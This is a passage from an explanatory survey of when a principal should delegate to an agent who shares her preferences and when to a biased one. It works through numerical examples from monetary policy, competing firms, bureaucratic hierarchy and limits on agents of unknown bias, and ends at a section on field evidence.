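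Suppose that each of a party's eleven members knows the result of one trial of the kind just described. The median member has a bias of 0, five members have a bias of 0.15, and the other five have biases of −0.2, −0.35, −0.5, −0.65 and −0.8. If the median member leads, no one's bias is close enough to hers for them to tell her the truth, so she decides on her own trial alone, with an expected loss of 1/18, or 0.056. If one of the five at 0.15 leads, the other four report honestly to him and he decides on five trials. Her expected loss is then 0.15² + 1/42, or 0.046, so she prefers that he lead.

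Dewan and Squintani show that the median member's preference decides a majority vote, so the party elects the less moderate but better-informed leader. This choice can be bad for the group as a whole. In the example, the eleven members' losses total 2.6 under this leader and would total 2.2 under the median member, because the scattered members lose more from the leader's position than they gain from his knowledge.

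The paper calls this a reversal of the ally principle, but the two candidates are not otherwise equal, since one has four honest informants and the other has none. The leader can rely only on colleagues whose preferences are close to his, so closeness matters for choosing whom to believe even when it does not decide who should lead.

Dewan and Squintani extend the argument to elections between two parties. A leader who moves towards the centre without his colleagues may lose their honest advice, and his party can lose an election it would have won had he stayed where he was. They suggest that Tony Blair succeeded as a moderate partly because senior colleagues had moved towards the centre too.

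## The case for an agent whose bias offsets another force

A biased agent can help the principal even when everyone already knows the facts, because his decision is seldom the only thing that determines the outcome. Suppose the minister expects lawsuits from food companies to weaken every contaminant limit by 0.1. If the agency head has a bias of b, the final limit differs from the one she wants by b − 0.1, and her loss is

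(b − 0.1)²

Her loss is 0.01 if the head is an ally and zero if the head wants every limit 0.1 stricter than she does.

Her best agent has a bias as large as the other force and in the opposite direction. She therefore has to know how large the force is, and the force must not grow in response to her choice. If the companies fought harder against a stricter head and weakened his limits by 0.2, he would do her no more good than the ally. Economists and political scientists have studied this argument most closely where the other force is the principal's own future temptation, a rival's reaction or the resistance of an agency's staff.

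### A principal who does not trust herself later

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and deterrence, described the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who threatens to punish disobedience may be reluctant to carry out the punishment, or see no profit in it, once the threat has failed. Schelling gave this as a reason for using thugs and sadists to collect extortion or guard prisoners, and for conspicuously giving authority to a military commander whose motives are known. He concluded that a rational player may want "irrational partners or agents".

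Suppose that if a neighbour raided across the border, a government would lose 5 and the neighbour would gain 3. If the government retaliated, the neighbour would lose 6 and the government another 2. After a raid, the government would rather do nothing, and the neighbour knows this, so it raids. A commander who gets satisfaction worth more than 2 from retaliating would retaliate. If the government leaves the decision to such a commander, the neighbour does not raid and the government loses nothing.

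The government avoids any loss only as long as the threat works. If the neighbour misjudges the commander and raids anyway with probability q, the government's expected loss is 7q, which is less than the 5 it would lose without him only if q is below about 0.71. Choosing a commander far more vengeful than necessary would not deter this raid any better, and he might also retaliate against acts the government would have been right to ignore.

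In monetary policy, society is the principal, and it is tempted to stimulate the economy too much. It wants higher output, and a central bank can raise output for a while by creating more inflation than people expected. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can therefore gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about stable inflation, and less about employment, than society does.

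In a simple version of the model, output is measured from its normal level and equals surprise inflation plus a random shock, u. Surprise inflation is actual inflation minus the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages. It raises output because prices go up while wages stay put, so firms hire more workers. Society wants inflation to be zero and output to be k above normal, and its loss is

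½[a(output − k)² + inflation²]

where a is the weight it gives to output. The banker sees the shock before setting inflation, but people agree wages before it arrives. If expected inflation is e, a banker who gives output a weight of w sets inflation at

w(e + k − u)/(1 + w)

The shock averages zero, so the only forecast that is right on average is e = wk. Substituting this forecast gives

inflation = wk − wu/(1 + w)

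output = u/(1 + w)

On average, the banker creates inflation of wk and no extra output, because everybody expected the inflation. He still does some good by softening shocks, since only a fraction 1/(1 + w) of each one reaches output.

Now let a, k and the variance of the shock all equal 1. Society's expected loss is

½[1 + w² + (1 + w²)/(1 + w)²]

The first term is the loss from average output falling short of society's target, which no banker can prevent. The second is the loss from average inflation, and the third is the loss from shocks.

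| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches output | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ally) | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Society's own weight on output is the best one for dealing with shocks, so a small departure from it barely increases the loss from shocks. If w falls from 1 to 0.9, that loss grows by less than 0.001, while the loss from average inflation shrinks by 0.095. But a banker who ignored output completely would do nothing to protect it from shocks. Raising his weight on output from 0 to 0.1 would increase the loss from average inflation by 0.005 and reduce the loss from shocks by 0.083. The best weight therefore lies between 0 and 1. Rogoff's ideal banker likewise puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and the drawback of appointing him is that employment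 varies too much when supply shocks are large.

If k were zero, society would face no temptation and should appoint an ally. If there were no shocks, it should choose a banker who cares only about inflation. Increasing the shock variance from 1 to 4 raises the best weight from 0.31 to about 0.53.

Society would do better still with a banker who gives output the same weight as it does but wants output at its normal level, not above. He has no reason to create surprise inflation, so average inflation is zero, and he responds to shocks exactly as society would like. The expected loss is 0.75, the same as if society could commit to zero average inflation while still softening shocks. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998) that central bankers in fact aim for normal output.

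### Whether the principal has only moved the problem

The economist Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegation relocates the commitment problem without solving it. A government that gives in to temptation when it sets inflation itself may also give in to the temptation to interfere with the central banker.

In the example, people expect inflation of 0.31 under the best banker. In a year without a shock he sets it at 0.31, but once expectations are set, society would prefer 0.65, and overruling him would reduce its loss by 0.12. In a deep recession, with a shock of −3, he sets inflation at 1.02 when society would prefer 2.15, and overruling him would reduce its loss by 1.29. If the government could overrule him freely, people would expect it to, so expected inflation would return to 1 and society's expected loss to 1.25.

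One reply is that overruling takes time. Surprise inflation raises output only until people renegotiate their wages. If the government has to pass a law to dismiss the banker and parliament debates it for months, people can revise their expectations before policy changes, and the government would get the inflation without the extra output. This reply is much weaker if a finance minister can change the banker's mind with a private phone call.

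Another reply is that overruling the banker has to be costly, but not impossible. Susanne Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a government that can overrule a conservative banker at a cost. If the cost in the example were 0.5, the government would leave him alone in a normal year but would want to overrule him in the deep recession. He would foresee this and raise inflation just enough to keep his independence, to about 1.45 if expectations stayed at 0.31. Lohmann found that a cost above zero but not prohibitive is best for society, because it makes the banker flexible when shocks are extreme.

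Who receives the power also affects whether a promise to leave the agent alone is believable. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet compare delegation to a legislature with delegation to an executive. They find that when policymakers have a large bias, an executive with a narrow mandate is better, because this prevents the parties from bargaining their way out of the limits later. But if the model takes the bias as given, delegating to the executive is typically not credible, while delegating to the legislature typically is.

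A principal could instead appoint an ally as central banker and restrict him by law. But the banker may be the only one who knows the shock, so nobody else can tell whether he raised inflation to soften a recession or to surprise people. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, analyse how much discretion to give a monetary authority with such private information when everybody agrees on society's objective.

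### Rivals who react to the appointment

In the 1980s, several economists applied Schelling's idea to competing firms and called it strategic delegation. John Vickers (1985) and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) studied owners who want only profit but may gain by delegating decisions to managers who also want sales.

Suppose two firms make the same product. M is the gap between the highest price that any customer would pay and the cost of making one unit. Each unit that either firm sells lowers the price of every unit by 1. If one firm produces q and the other produces r, the first firm's profit is

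q(M − q − r)

With a manager who cares only about profit, each firm produces M/3 and earns M²/9. Now suppose one owner appoints a manager who acts as though every sale were worth an extra t to him. The rival expects him to produce more, which would lower the price, and therefore produces less itself. The outputs become

q = (M + 2t)/3 and r = (M − t)/3

and the aggressive manager's firm earns

(M + 2t)(M − t)/9

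The owner's profit is largest when t is M/4, where it reaches M²/8 and the rival's profit falls to M²/16. If the rival's output were fixed, the manager would earn less for his owner than an ally would, because he produces more. She gains because the rival cuts its output in response.

The rival's owner can do the same. If both owners choose managers this way, each sets t = M/5 and earns 2M²/25, less than each would earn if both appointed allies. The table uses M = 30.

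| Managers | Outputs | Profit per unit | Owners' profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both care only about profit | 10 and 10 | 10 | 100 and 100 |
| One is aggressive | 15 and 7.5 | 7.5 | 112.5 and 56.25 |
| Both are aggressive | 12 and 12 | 6 | 72 and 72 |

Neither owner would gain by being the only one to go back to an ally. If she did so while her rival kept his aggressive manager, she would earn only 64. Customers gain from the lower price, but both owners would be better off if the law required them to appoint managers who shared their aims.

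The useful bias changes direction if firms compete by setting prices. Fershtman and Judd found that owners then want managers who compete less fiercely than they would themselves. Suppose each firm makes its product at no cost and sells 30 units, minus its own price, plus half its rival's price. If both managers care only about profit, each firm charges 20 and earns 400. An owner who appoints a manager with a taste for high prices encourages the rival to charge more too. If both owners choose their managers with this in mind, prices rise to about 21.8 and each firm earns about 416. Both owners gain from managers who don't share their aims, while customers pay more. An owner who misjudged how her rivals compete could easily pick a manager with the wrong bias.

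Either way, a biased manager helps only if the rival can observe the appointment. Suppose one owner in the quantity game secretly hires the aggressive manager. The rival still produces 10 because it doesn't know about the appointment. The manager produces 13.75, the price falls, and the owner earns 86 instead of 100. For any fixed output by the rival, the owner does best with a manager who maximises profit, so the ally principle holds for secret appointments. Michael Katz examined this problem in 1991 for games where people act through agents whose contracts their opponents cannot see.

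Rivals also have to believe that the manager will behave as he seems likely to. If they expect him to produce 15 and cut their own output to 7.5, his owner could raise her profit from 112.5 to 127 by privately telling him to produce only 11.25. A rival who suspects such an instruction will not cut its output. A person's known character may be harder to change secretly than a bonus scheme, so an owner has some reason to choose a manager for his temperament even if she could have written the same incentive into his contract.

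Negotiators can help in the same way. Suppose the owner of a house would accept 60 for it, a buyer would pay up to 100, and the two would normally split the difference at 80. An agent known to insist on at least 70 would get 85. But if the buyer would pay no more than 65, the agent loses a sale the owner would have made at 62.5. Hiring the agent gains the owner 5 when the buyer would pay 100 and loses her 2.5 when the buyer would pay only 65, so she should hire him only if fewer than two thirds of buyers are of the second kind.

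### Staff whom the agency head cannot fully control

Few agency heads write the first draft of their agency's policies. In Jo's model, the staff choose an initial policy, and the head either accepts it or pays a fixed cost to replace it with his own. The staff and the head all know the state of the world. The principal chooses the head but not the staff, since civil servants get their jobs through examinations and qualifications and are hard to dismiss.

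Outcomes lie on a scale where 0 is the one the principal wants. Overruling the staff is burdensome for the head, so he accepts any policy within some slack, s, of his own ideal. Staff whose ideal is further away than that will therefore choose the acceptable policy closest to their own ideal.

Suppose s is 0.3 and the staff want −0.8. If the head is a perfect ally who wants 0, the staff choose −0.3, which he dislikes, but not enough to overrule them. If the head wants 0.3, the lowest policy he will accept is 0. If the staff tried −0.05, he would replace it with 0.3, which is worse for them. They therefore choose 0, which is the policy the principal wants, even though neither the head nor the staff share her preference.

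Jo calls this the overshooting effect. The principal's best head always wants an outcome s away from hers, on the opposite side from the staff. His position does not depend on how far away the staff are, so the principal only has to know which way they lean and how hard it is to overrule them. Misjudging how hard it is could still hurt her. If s were really 0.1 rather than 0.3, the head who wants 0.3 would produce an outcome of 0.2, while an ally would have produced −0.1.

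An agency may not have a single set of preferences. Suppose the staff want 0, the head wants 0.4, and he overrules them only if doing so moves the outcome by more than 0.3. If the available policies are 0 and 0.2, the agency adopts 0. If they are 0.2 and 0.4, it adopts 0.2. But if they are 0 and 0.4, the head overrules the staff and the agency adopts 0.4. No single ranking of the three policies could produce these choices, so the agency may have no preferences that a principal could compare with her own.

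She might instead look for an agency whose members are all as close to her as possible, but this can fail too. With s still at 0.3, suppose one agency's head wants −0.1 and its staff want −0.2. The head accepts what the staff want, so the outcome is −0.2. In a second agency, the head wants −0.3 and the staff want 0.25. The staff can push the policy only as far as 0, which is the principal's ideal. The second agency's head and staff are both further from her than the first's, but they are biased in opposite directions.

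Jo also uses the model to explain why governments tolerate agencies whose heads have so little control. The political scientist Terry Moe attributes weak agencies to compromise, in which each side wants a structure that its opponents could not easily use later. In Jo's account, the principal allows for the weakness when she chooses the head. If a reform then cut s from 0.3 to 0.1, the outcome under the head who wants 0.3 would move from 0 to 0.2, so the principal would have reason to oppose the reform.

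Feinstein and Nou (2022) provide some evidence that career staff hold lasting power. They examined more than forty years of records in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and found that when political appointees delegate their statutory powers, they give most of them to civil servants rather than to other appointees. Later appointees rarely take these powers back. The study does not measure how hard it is to overrule a civil servant, and Feinstein and Nou think appointees delegate this way for strategic political reasons, so some appointees may have given up control on purpose.

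The case for overshooting depends on how a head controls his staff. In one extension, he does not always notice what they have done. Suppose he notices half the time, s is 0.3, and everyone's loss equals the distance between the outcome and their ideal. Staff whose ideal is more than 0.6 from the head's stop compromising and choose what they want, hoping he misses it. If the staff's ideal is −0.8, an ally gives the principal 0 half the time and −0.8 the other half, for an average loss of 0.40. A head who wants 0.3 gives her an average loss of 0.55. The ally principle therefore holds again when the staff are far away and the head often fails to notice what they do. If he noticed 80% of the time, the staff would compromise again and the head who wants 0.3 would deliver 0, the principal's ideal.

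In another extension, the head can make small corrections easily but finds larger ones increasingly hard. His views then have no effect on the final policy, because the staff anticipate his correction and offset it. Suppose he always moves a policy halfway from the staff's proposal to his own ideal. Staff who want −0.8 under a head who wants 0.3 will propose −1.9, and his correction brings the policy to −0.8. The principal should therefore choose the agency whose staff have preferences closest to the principal's own, regardless of who leads it.

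This result holds only if the staff can make proposals as extreme as they like. If the law prevented them from proposing anything below −1, an allied head would bring the policy to −0.5, and a head who wants 1 would bring it to 0. The head's views would matter again, and the principal would want a head whose views are further from hers than in the original example.

Jo also considers staff who know something that the head does not. This knowledge does not let them move the average outcome closer to their ideal than in the basic model. But a head and staff with similar views communicate better and so produce less uncertain results, and the principal has to weigh this lower uncertainty against a better average outcome. Sometimes she still prefers an agency whose members are not her allies. Jo and Rothenberg (2014), in *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, conclude that hierarchy alone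 is enough to undercut the ally principle. It also makes an agency's views harder to measure, they add, which matters for testing the principle.

In all these cases the principal would do at least as well with allies throughout the agency. A head and staff who both wanted 0 would choose 0, however hard it was to overrule anyone. Appointing someone who overshoots helps her because she can choose only one of the people who determine the outcome.

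### Delegating to enemies

Rogoff's banker and Jo's overshooting head are examples of what Gersen and Vermeule call the enemy principle. The term also covers agents who are useful for reasons other than an offsetting bias, and "potential enemies", whose preferences the principal does not know when she delegates. For instance, a legislature that gives a power to the presidency does not know who will hold it after the next election. Gersen and Vermeule want a general theory of delegation that specifies when a principal should prefer an ally and when an enemy.

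One of the essay's examples is the law clerks who help American judges research and draft opinions. Some Supreme Court justices hire only clerks who share their ideology. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article on the essay, excerpted by Harvard Law School, others have found that an ideological opponent who works hard can be worth more than an ally who works slightly less hard. The article adds the qualification "given the constraints of the job", which is important because the justice can rewrite a clerk's draft and decides how to vote, so the clerk's disagreement can do little damage.

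Antonin Scalia, a conservative justice, typically hired one liberal clerk to work alongside three conservatives. The liberal clerk could offset any tendency among the others to overlook the same objections. But Dorf (2016), drawing on the law professor Gil Seinfeld's account of the practice, notes in *Two Cheers for Counterclerks* that Scalia did not want this clerk to challenge his fundamental assumptions. He chose an opponent only for a narrow task, under close supervision.

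An opponent can also be useful to offset other people's suspicion. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2006) argue that voters and legislators cannot tell a well-motivated president from a badly motivated one, so they may withhold discretion that they would have liked a good president to have, which leaves everyone worse off. Posner and Vermeule suggest that a good president could show her motives by accepting constraints such as independent commissions within the executive branch.

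The same reasoning can favour putting an opponent in charge of a sensitive power. Suppose a good president gains 1 from having the power and loses 0.1 because the opponent sometimes decides differently from her, leaving her ahead by 0.9. A bad president wants the power only to abuse it, and the opponent would prevent that, so she gains nothing by making the same appointment. Legislators can then trust a president who appoints an opponent. The appointment is not a reliable signal if a bad president can find a nominal opponent who will do as she asks, or can dismiss a real one after receiving the power.

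### An enemy whom the principal cannot keep out

Gersen and Vermeule's principals choose enemies as their agents, but Delgado-Vega and Schneider (2024), in *Embracing the Enemy*, consider a principal who would rather exclude the enemy and cannot. Two agents, a friend and an enemy, compete in each period for the right to set policy, and both value power for its own sake. The principal cannot set policy herself. She can endorse one of the agents, which makes him more likely to lead but does not guarantee it. An example is a centrist party that influences which of its rivals governs.

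Suppose the friend wants a policy of 0, the enemy wants 1 and the principal agrees completely with the friend. Whoever she endorses has a 75% chance of leading. With only one period, she would endorse the friend, because whoever led would choose the policy he wanted.

Delgado-Vega and Schneider show that if the contest continues indefinitely and she can commit to a plan, her best plan is to endorse the friend only until the enemy first wins. From then on, she endorses the enemy as long as he chooses a moderate policy whenever he leads. If he breaks this bargain, she endorses the friend forever. The friend needs no inducement because he already wants what she wants.

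How much the enemy moderates depends on how much he values power. Suppose leading for a period is worth 0.5 to him, and everyone values each period 80% as much as the one before it. Under the paper's condition for keeping an agreement, he will accept a policy of 0.25. He leads three quarters of the time, so the principal's average loss per period is 0.19. If she kept endorsing the friend, the enemy would lead a quarter of the time and choose 1, and her average loss would be 0.25.

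If leading is worth only 0.2 to the enemy, he will moderate only to 0.4, and the principal's average loss after the bargain is 0.30. She would still want to make the bargain when he first wins, because it immediately moves the policy from 1 to 0.4. But in every later period she would be better off endorsing the friend again, so the commitment problem returns. If she cannot bind herself, the enemy expects her to break her promise and does not moderate at all. Delgado-Vega and Schneider find that when the principal agrees fully with the friend, she can sustain either the whole bargain or none of it. If she is closer to the centre, cooperation declines as the agents value power less, but it does not disappear all at once.

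Delgado-Vega and Schneider conclude that a principal should not follow the ally principle forever, though it is not wrong in general. In their model, the principal still prefers the friend to lead in any single period, and embraces the enemy only because he will sometimes win anyway. But if she disagrees somewhat with the friend and the contest repeats often enough, she prefers to have an enemy in the organisation. She can then threaten to support the enemy unless the friend chooses policies closer to what she wants.

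## Unknown preferences and competing remedies

A principal who wants a particular bias in her agent has to know what his bias is, and so does a principal who wants none. Most of the models so far assume that she knows. When she doesn't, an informed agent with full discretion gives her an expected loss of

(mean bias)² + variance of the bias

Suppose one of the minister's candidates belongs to her party and has said little about contaminants. Her best guess is that he has no bias, but her uncertainty about his bias has a standard deviation of 0.2, so her expected loss with him is 0.04. An outsider has published his views for twenty years, and she knows his bias is 0.15, so her loss with him is 0.0225. She should appoint the outsider, even though her best guess is that the party member shares her preferences exactly.

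The ally principle holds if "closest" means the smallest expected squared distance, but not if it means a shared party label or a best guess about the agent's preferences, which is often all a principal has. A candidate with a known bias is better than a supposed ally whenever that bias is smaller than the standard deviation of the ally's bias.

It also helps the minister to learn more about the supposed ally. If his bias follows a normal distribution and she can discover it before she decides, she will appoint him when it is less than 0.15 in either direction and the outsider otherwise. This reduces her expected loss from 0.0225 to 0.014.

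### How exact the knowledge has to be

By the same arithmetic, uncertainty can cancel the advantage of deliberately choosing a biased agent. When lawsuits weaken every limit by 0.1, the minister's loss is 0.01 lower with an agency head whose bias is 0.1 than with an ally. If she is sure of the ally's preferences but her estimate of the biased candidate's has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance adds 0.01 to her expected loss from the biased candidate, and the advantage disappears. If she is equally unsure of both, the variance adds the same amount to each loss, and the biased candidate is still better.

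Ball and Gao's case for an agent with a small bias requires much more precise knowledge of that bias, because the best bias is only a few hundredths. In the earlier example, an agent with a bias of 0.036 who learned nothing preferred a decision exactly halfway between the edges of the ban, 0.419 and 0.653, and took the lower one. If his bias is really 0.04, the upper edge is closer to what he wants, so he chooses 0.653 when he learns nothing. Her expected loss then rises to 0.034, compared with 0.029 for an ally with full discretion. If she misjudges his bias by 0.004, she loses about seven times what she hoped to gain.

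She can leave a margin for error by moving the whole ban upwards. Moving it by 0.01 protects her if his bias is up to 0.01 larger than she thought, but reduces her gain over delegating to the ally from 0.0007 to 0.0004. Moving it by 0.03 makes her slightly worse off than delegating to the ally.

In other cases where a non-ally is the better choice, the principal can make larger errors and still benefit. In the monetary policy example, any banker who gives output less weight than society does is better than an ally. In the food additive example, so is any candidate whose prior lies between 0.5 and the minister's own. The principal mainly has to choose an agent who differs in the right direction, and not by too much.

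### Limits for an agent of unknown bias

Sometimes the principal has to set the rules before she knows who the agent will be. In *Tying the Politicians' Hands*, Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who write a constitution for politicians they have not yet elected. The median voter expects politicians to be unbiased on average, but any one of them may be biased in either direction. A cap alone would not constrain politicians who want too little, so she also needs a floor.

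Suppose the politician's bias, on the scale from 0 to 1, is equally likely to be anything from −τ to τ, where τ is less than 1/2. Laussel and Long's best rule then permits every decision from τ/2 to 1 − τ/2. This range has a width of 1 − τ, so the politician gets less discretion when the voter is more uncertain about the politician's preferences. Greater uncertainty about the state increases discretion. The voter's expected loss under the best rule is τ²/3 − (9/32)τ³.

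| Largest possible bias, τ | Permitted decisions | Loss with full discretion | Loss with the best cap and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.013 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.053 | 0.035 |

If the supposed ally's bias is evenly spread, his τ is about 0.35. The best cap and floor reduce the minister's expected loss with him from 0.040 to 0.028. But she can also cap the outsider at 0.85, which reduces her expected loss with the outsider from 0.0225 to 0.018. These limits narrow the difference between the two candidates, but her expected loss is still lower with the outsider.

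Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, proves that with quadratic losses, the minister can do no better than impose one cap on everyone, even if she could let each candidate choose his own rule. Suppose a candidate's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. If she knew which, she would set a cap of 0.9 or 0.6, respectively. If she offers both caps, either kind of candidate will choose 0.9, since both want stricter limits than she does, so the choice doesn't reveal his bias. The best single cap is 0.71, which gives her an expected loss of 0.047, compared with 0.042 if she knew the bias.

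The principal could separate the two kinds of agent by putting a gap in the looser list. The less biased agent would accept the gap to keep the low decisions, which the more biased agent hardly ever wants. The gap leaves the average error unchanged but makes individual errors more variable. Tanner finds that it helps the principal only if her losses rise less steeply than the square of the error.

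### Many decisions under one rule

An agency head usually sets many limits, and the minister can make one rule that covers them all. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, looks for rules that give the principal the best result against the worst kind of agent she might face. These rules often produce what Frankel calls aligned delegation, in which every kind of agent behaves as if he shared the principal's preferences.

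Suppose the agent has an unknown but constant bias, b, and the minister fixes only the total of his decisions. His loss on one decision, a, in state θ is

(a − θ − b)² = (a − θ)² − 2b(a − θ) + b²

The first term is the minister's loss. The other terms, summed over all the decisions, depend only on the total of the agent's decisions, which he can't change. He can therefore reduce his own total loss only by reducing the minister's.

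For example, suppose three contaminants have harms of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the minister requires the three limits to add up to 1.5, so that they average 0.5. An agent with a bias of 0.3 would like limits of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. These add up to 2.1, so he lowers each by 0.2 and chooses 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. An agent with a bias of −0.2 would choose the same limits. Each limit is 0.1 too strict for the minister, because these contaminants happen to be less harmful than average.

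Such accidents matter less as the number of decisions, N, grows. If the states are independent and the agent sees them all before he decides, the expected loss per decision is 1/(12N). A budget of this kind is therefore better than full discretion when an agent with a bias of 0.2 makes at least three decisions, or when an agent with a bias of 0.1 makes at least nine.

A budget does not work against every kind of bias. An agent who dislikes extremes might give every contaminant a limit of 0.5, which also satisfies the rule. If the minister suspects that he reacts too weakly or too strongly to the evidence, she can fix both the average and the variance of his decisions. If she knows only that he wants stricter limits for more harmful substances, she can ask him to rank them and assign the limits herself. Any such agent will rank them honestly, because a false ranking would give a milder substance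 a stricter limit than a more harmful one, and he would prefer to swap the two. With ranking, her expected loss per decision is 1/[6(N + 1)].

The agent may also have to make each decision before he sees the next case. A quota then replaces the ranking, and he receives a fixed list of limits and uses each one once. The table shows Frankel's results as shares of the difference between deciding without information and getting the right decision every time.

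| Number of decisions | Ranking, all cases seen first | Budget, all cases seen first | Quota, one case at a time | Budget, one case at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 31% | 39% |

With enough independent decisions, these shares approach 100%, and the agent's bias makes no difference. A known ally with full discretion would still be at least as good. But if the minister has no such ally, she can choose the candidate who knows most or works hardest instead of looking for one. A budget would work well with the biased zealot from the earlier example, since it removes the effect of his constant bias while preserving his interest in accurate decisions.

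The rules depend on the agent treating all cases alike. A budget will not stop an official from giving one favoured company a lax limit and making up the total elsewhere. The high shares for large N also require that the harms do not all rise and fall together. If this year's contaminants are all unusually dangerous, a ranking will not show this, and a fixed total will force the agent to set limits that are too lax. When there is only one decision, a budget leaves the agent no discretion.

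### Pay, restrictions and advice

Budgets and quotas control an agent who already knows the facts. The argument for choosing an agent who is less certain than the principal is that he will investigate, and *Optimally Biased Expertise* compares this choice with other ways of getting an agent to do so. In the food additive example, the minister put the probability of harm at 0.7 and the best agent put it at 0.60.

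She could instead appoint a like-minded agent and pay him a bonus for allowing the additive. The bonus has the same effect as the taste described earlier for allowing products, so its ideal size is also 0.18, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. The agent then allows 27% of additives instead of 17%. In this model, if she used fines as well as bonuses, she could get him to make the same decisions as any agent she might have chosen for his beliefs.

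The minister could also pay the agent for correct decisions. This makes accuracy more valuable to the agent without favouring either answer, but the minister has to be able to find out whether the decision was right. The table also includes restricting the agent's choices.

| Arrangement | Minister's chance of a correct decision | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded agent | 0.80 | 0 |
| Agent with a prior of 0.60 | 0.82 | 0 |
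| Like-minded agent, bonus of 0.18 for allowing | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Like-minded agent, bonus of 0.1 for being right | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Like-minded agent who may only ban | 0.70 | 0 |

If money is worth as much to the minister as to the agent, both bonuses cost more than the 0.02 they gain her, so she does better to choose the doubtful agent. The paper concludes more generally that, at that value of money, she should not offer outcome-based pay to an agent whose beliefs are close to her own or to the best agent's. Such pay is worthwhile for some agents whose beliefs are further away, because better incentives improve their decisions more.

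A decision about a food additive affects millions of people, while the bonus goes to one official. If a unit of payment costs the minister less than about a quarter of what it is worth to the agent, a bonus for being right is worth paying. She can then get a like-minded agent to investigate properly, provided the truth comes out while he can still collect the bonus, which it probably won't for a contaminant that takes thirty years to cause disease.

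She can pay for decisions without learning the truth. She can also balance bonuses with fines so that the scheme costs her almost nothing on average, for example by paying him 0.13 for each additive he allows and charging him 0.05 for each one he bans. So if she is free to reward and fine an official according to his decisions, she doesn't need a non-ally. Few ministers could do this, and a public bonus for allowing food additives would be hard to defend. According to the paper, a quota has the same effect in its model, so she could instead require the like-minded agent to allow about 27% of additives.

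Restricting the agent's choices does not help in this model. He and the minister agree on which option is most likely to be right, so forbidding it would hurt her more than any extra investigation could help. In the three-farm example, a rule against closing the first farm would guarantee a mistake in 55% of cases by her own estimate. On a continuous scale, the next-best option may be only slightly worse, which is why forbidding the middle options could be useful in Szalay's model and in Ball and Gao's. Even there, also choosing a biased agent adds very little.

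She could also keep the decision and ask only for advice. If she appoints the agent with a prior of 0.60 as an adviser and he recommends a ban, her probability of harm rises from 0.70 to 0.86. If he recommends allowing the additive, it falls to 0.28. She therefore follows his advice either way, and he investigates as he would if the decision were his. So even if she keeps authority, she still does best by choosing the doubtful candidate.

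A principal who keeps authority also risks getting no useful advice. If the adviser expects her to ignore him, he has no reason to investigate, and she is then right to ignore him. Full delegation rules out this outcome. Advice makes a non-ally unnecessary when the principal can see how much work the adviser has done and refuse to listen if he has done too little, as in the model by Argenziano and colleagues.

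### A second expert

All of these tools assume a single agent. *A delegation-based theory of expertise*, by Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, lets the principal choose between proposals from two experts. Each expert has his own imperfect estimate of the state and makes a proposal that he must carry out if the principal accepts it. She knows almost nothing about the state and cannot amend the proposals.

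If both experts want a higher decision than the decision-maker does, she should always take the lower proposal. The experts respond by exaggerating. If an expert's proposal is chosen, his rival's estimate was probably higher, which suggests that his own was too low, so he raises his proposal in advance to allow for this. Bidders at an auction face the reverse problem, since the winner has probably overestimated what the object is worth.

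If the experts' errors are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1, two experts with the same bias, b, each add b + 0.056 to their estimates. The lower of the two estimates is too low by 0.056 on average, which cancels the extra 0.056, so the principal gets an average bias of b, as she would with one expert. But the winning proposal varies less around that average because it draws on both estimates. The table uses the same assumptions.

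| Experts' biases | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|
| 0 (one expert) | 0.0100 |
| 0.05 (one expert) | 0.0125 |
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.0094 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.0093 |
| 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.0115 |
| 0 and 0 | 0.0068 |

A second expert helps even when the first is unbiased and the second has a bias of 0.1. Two moderately biased experts are also better than one perfect ally. The principal does worse with two experts biased in opposite directions than with two who share a bias, because the one with the lower bias wins most of the time and she makes little use of what the other knows. Ambrus and colleagues contrast this with models of persuasion, in which opposed experts help by forcing each other to reveal evidence.

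The last row shows that the second expert is useful for his estimate, and that his bias only reduces that usefulness. A minister who can find two competent allies should therefore let them compete rather than bring in a non-ally. If she can find only one, a biased rival is worth adding.

This depends on the proposals being binding. When experts only advise, adding an ally can make another adviser less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. In the model, as the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the aligned one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, she replaces the informed adviser.

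The model of trials from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the informed adviser has seen three trials and the ally has seen one. If the leader hears from both, each success moves her decision by 1/6, and the informed adviser reports honestly if his bias is at most half that, or 0.083. If she hears only from him, each success moves her decision by 1/5, and he reports honestly if his bias is at most 0.1. With a bias of 0.09, he is therefore honest only if she doesn't consult the ally. Her expected loss is then 0.033, compared with 0.056 if she relied on the ally alone.

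## What appointments in government and firms show

Most field research on the ally principle relies on statutes, because legislatures publish the powers they delegate. A smaller body of work looks at who was appointed and how well they did the job, since presidents and companies seldom release their shortlists.

### How much discretion legislatures give

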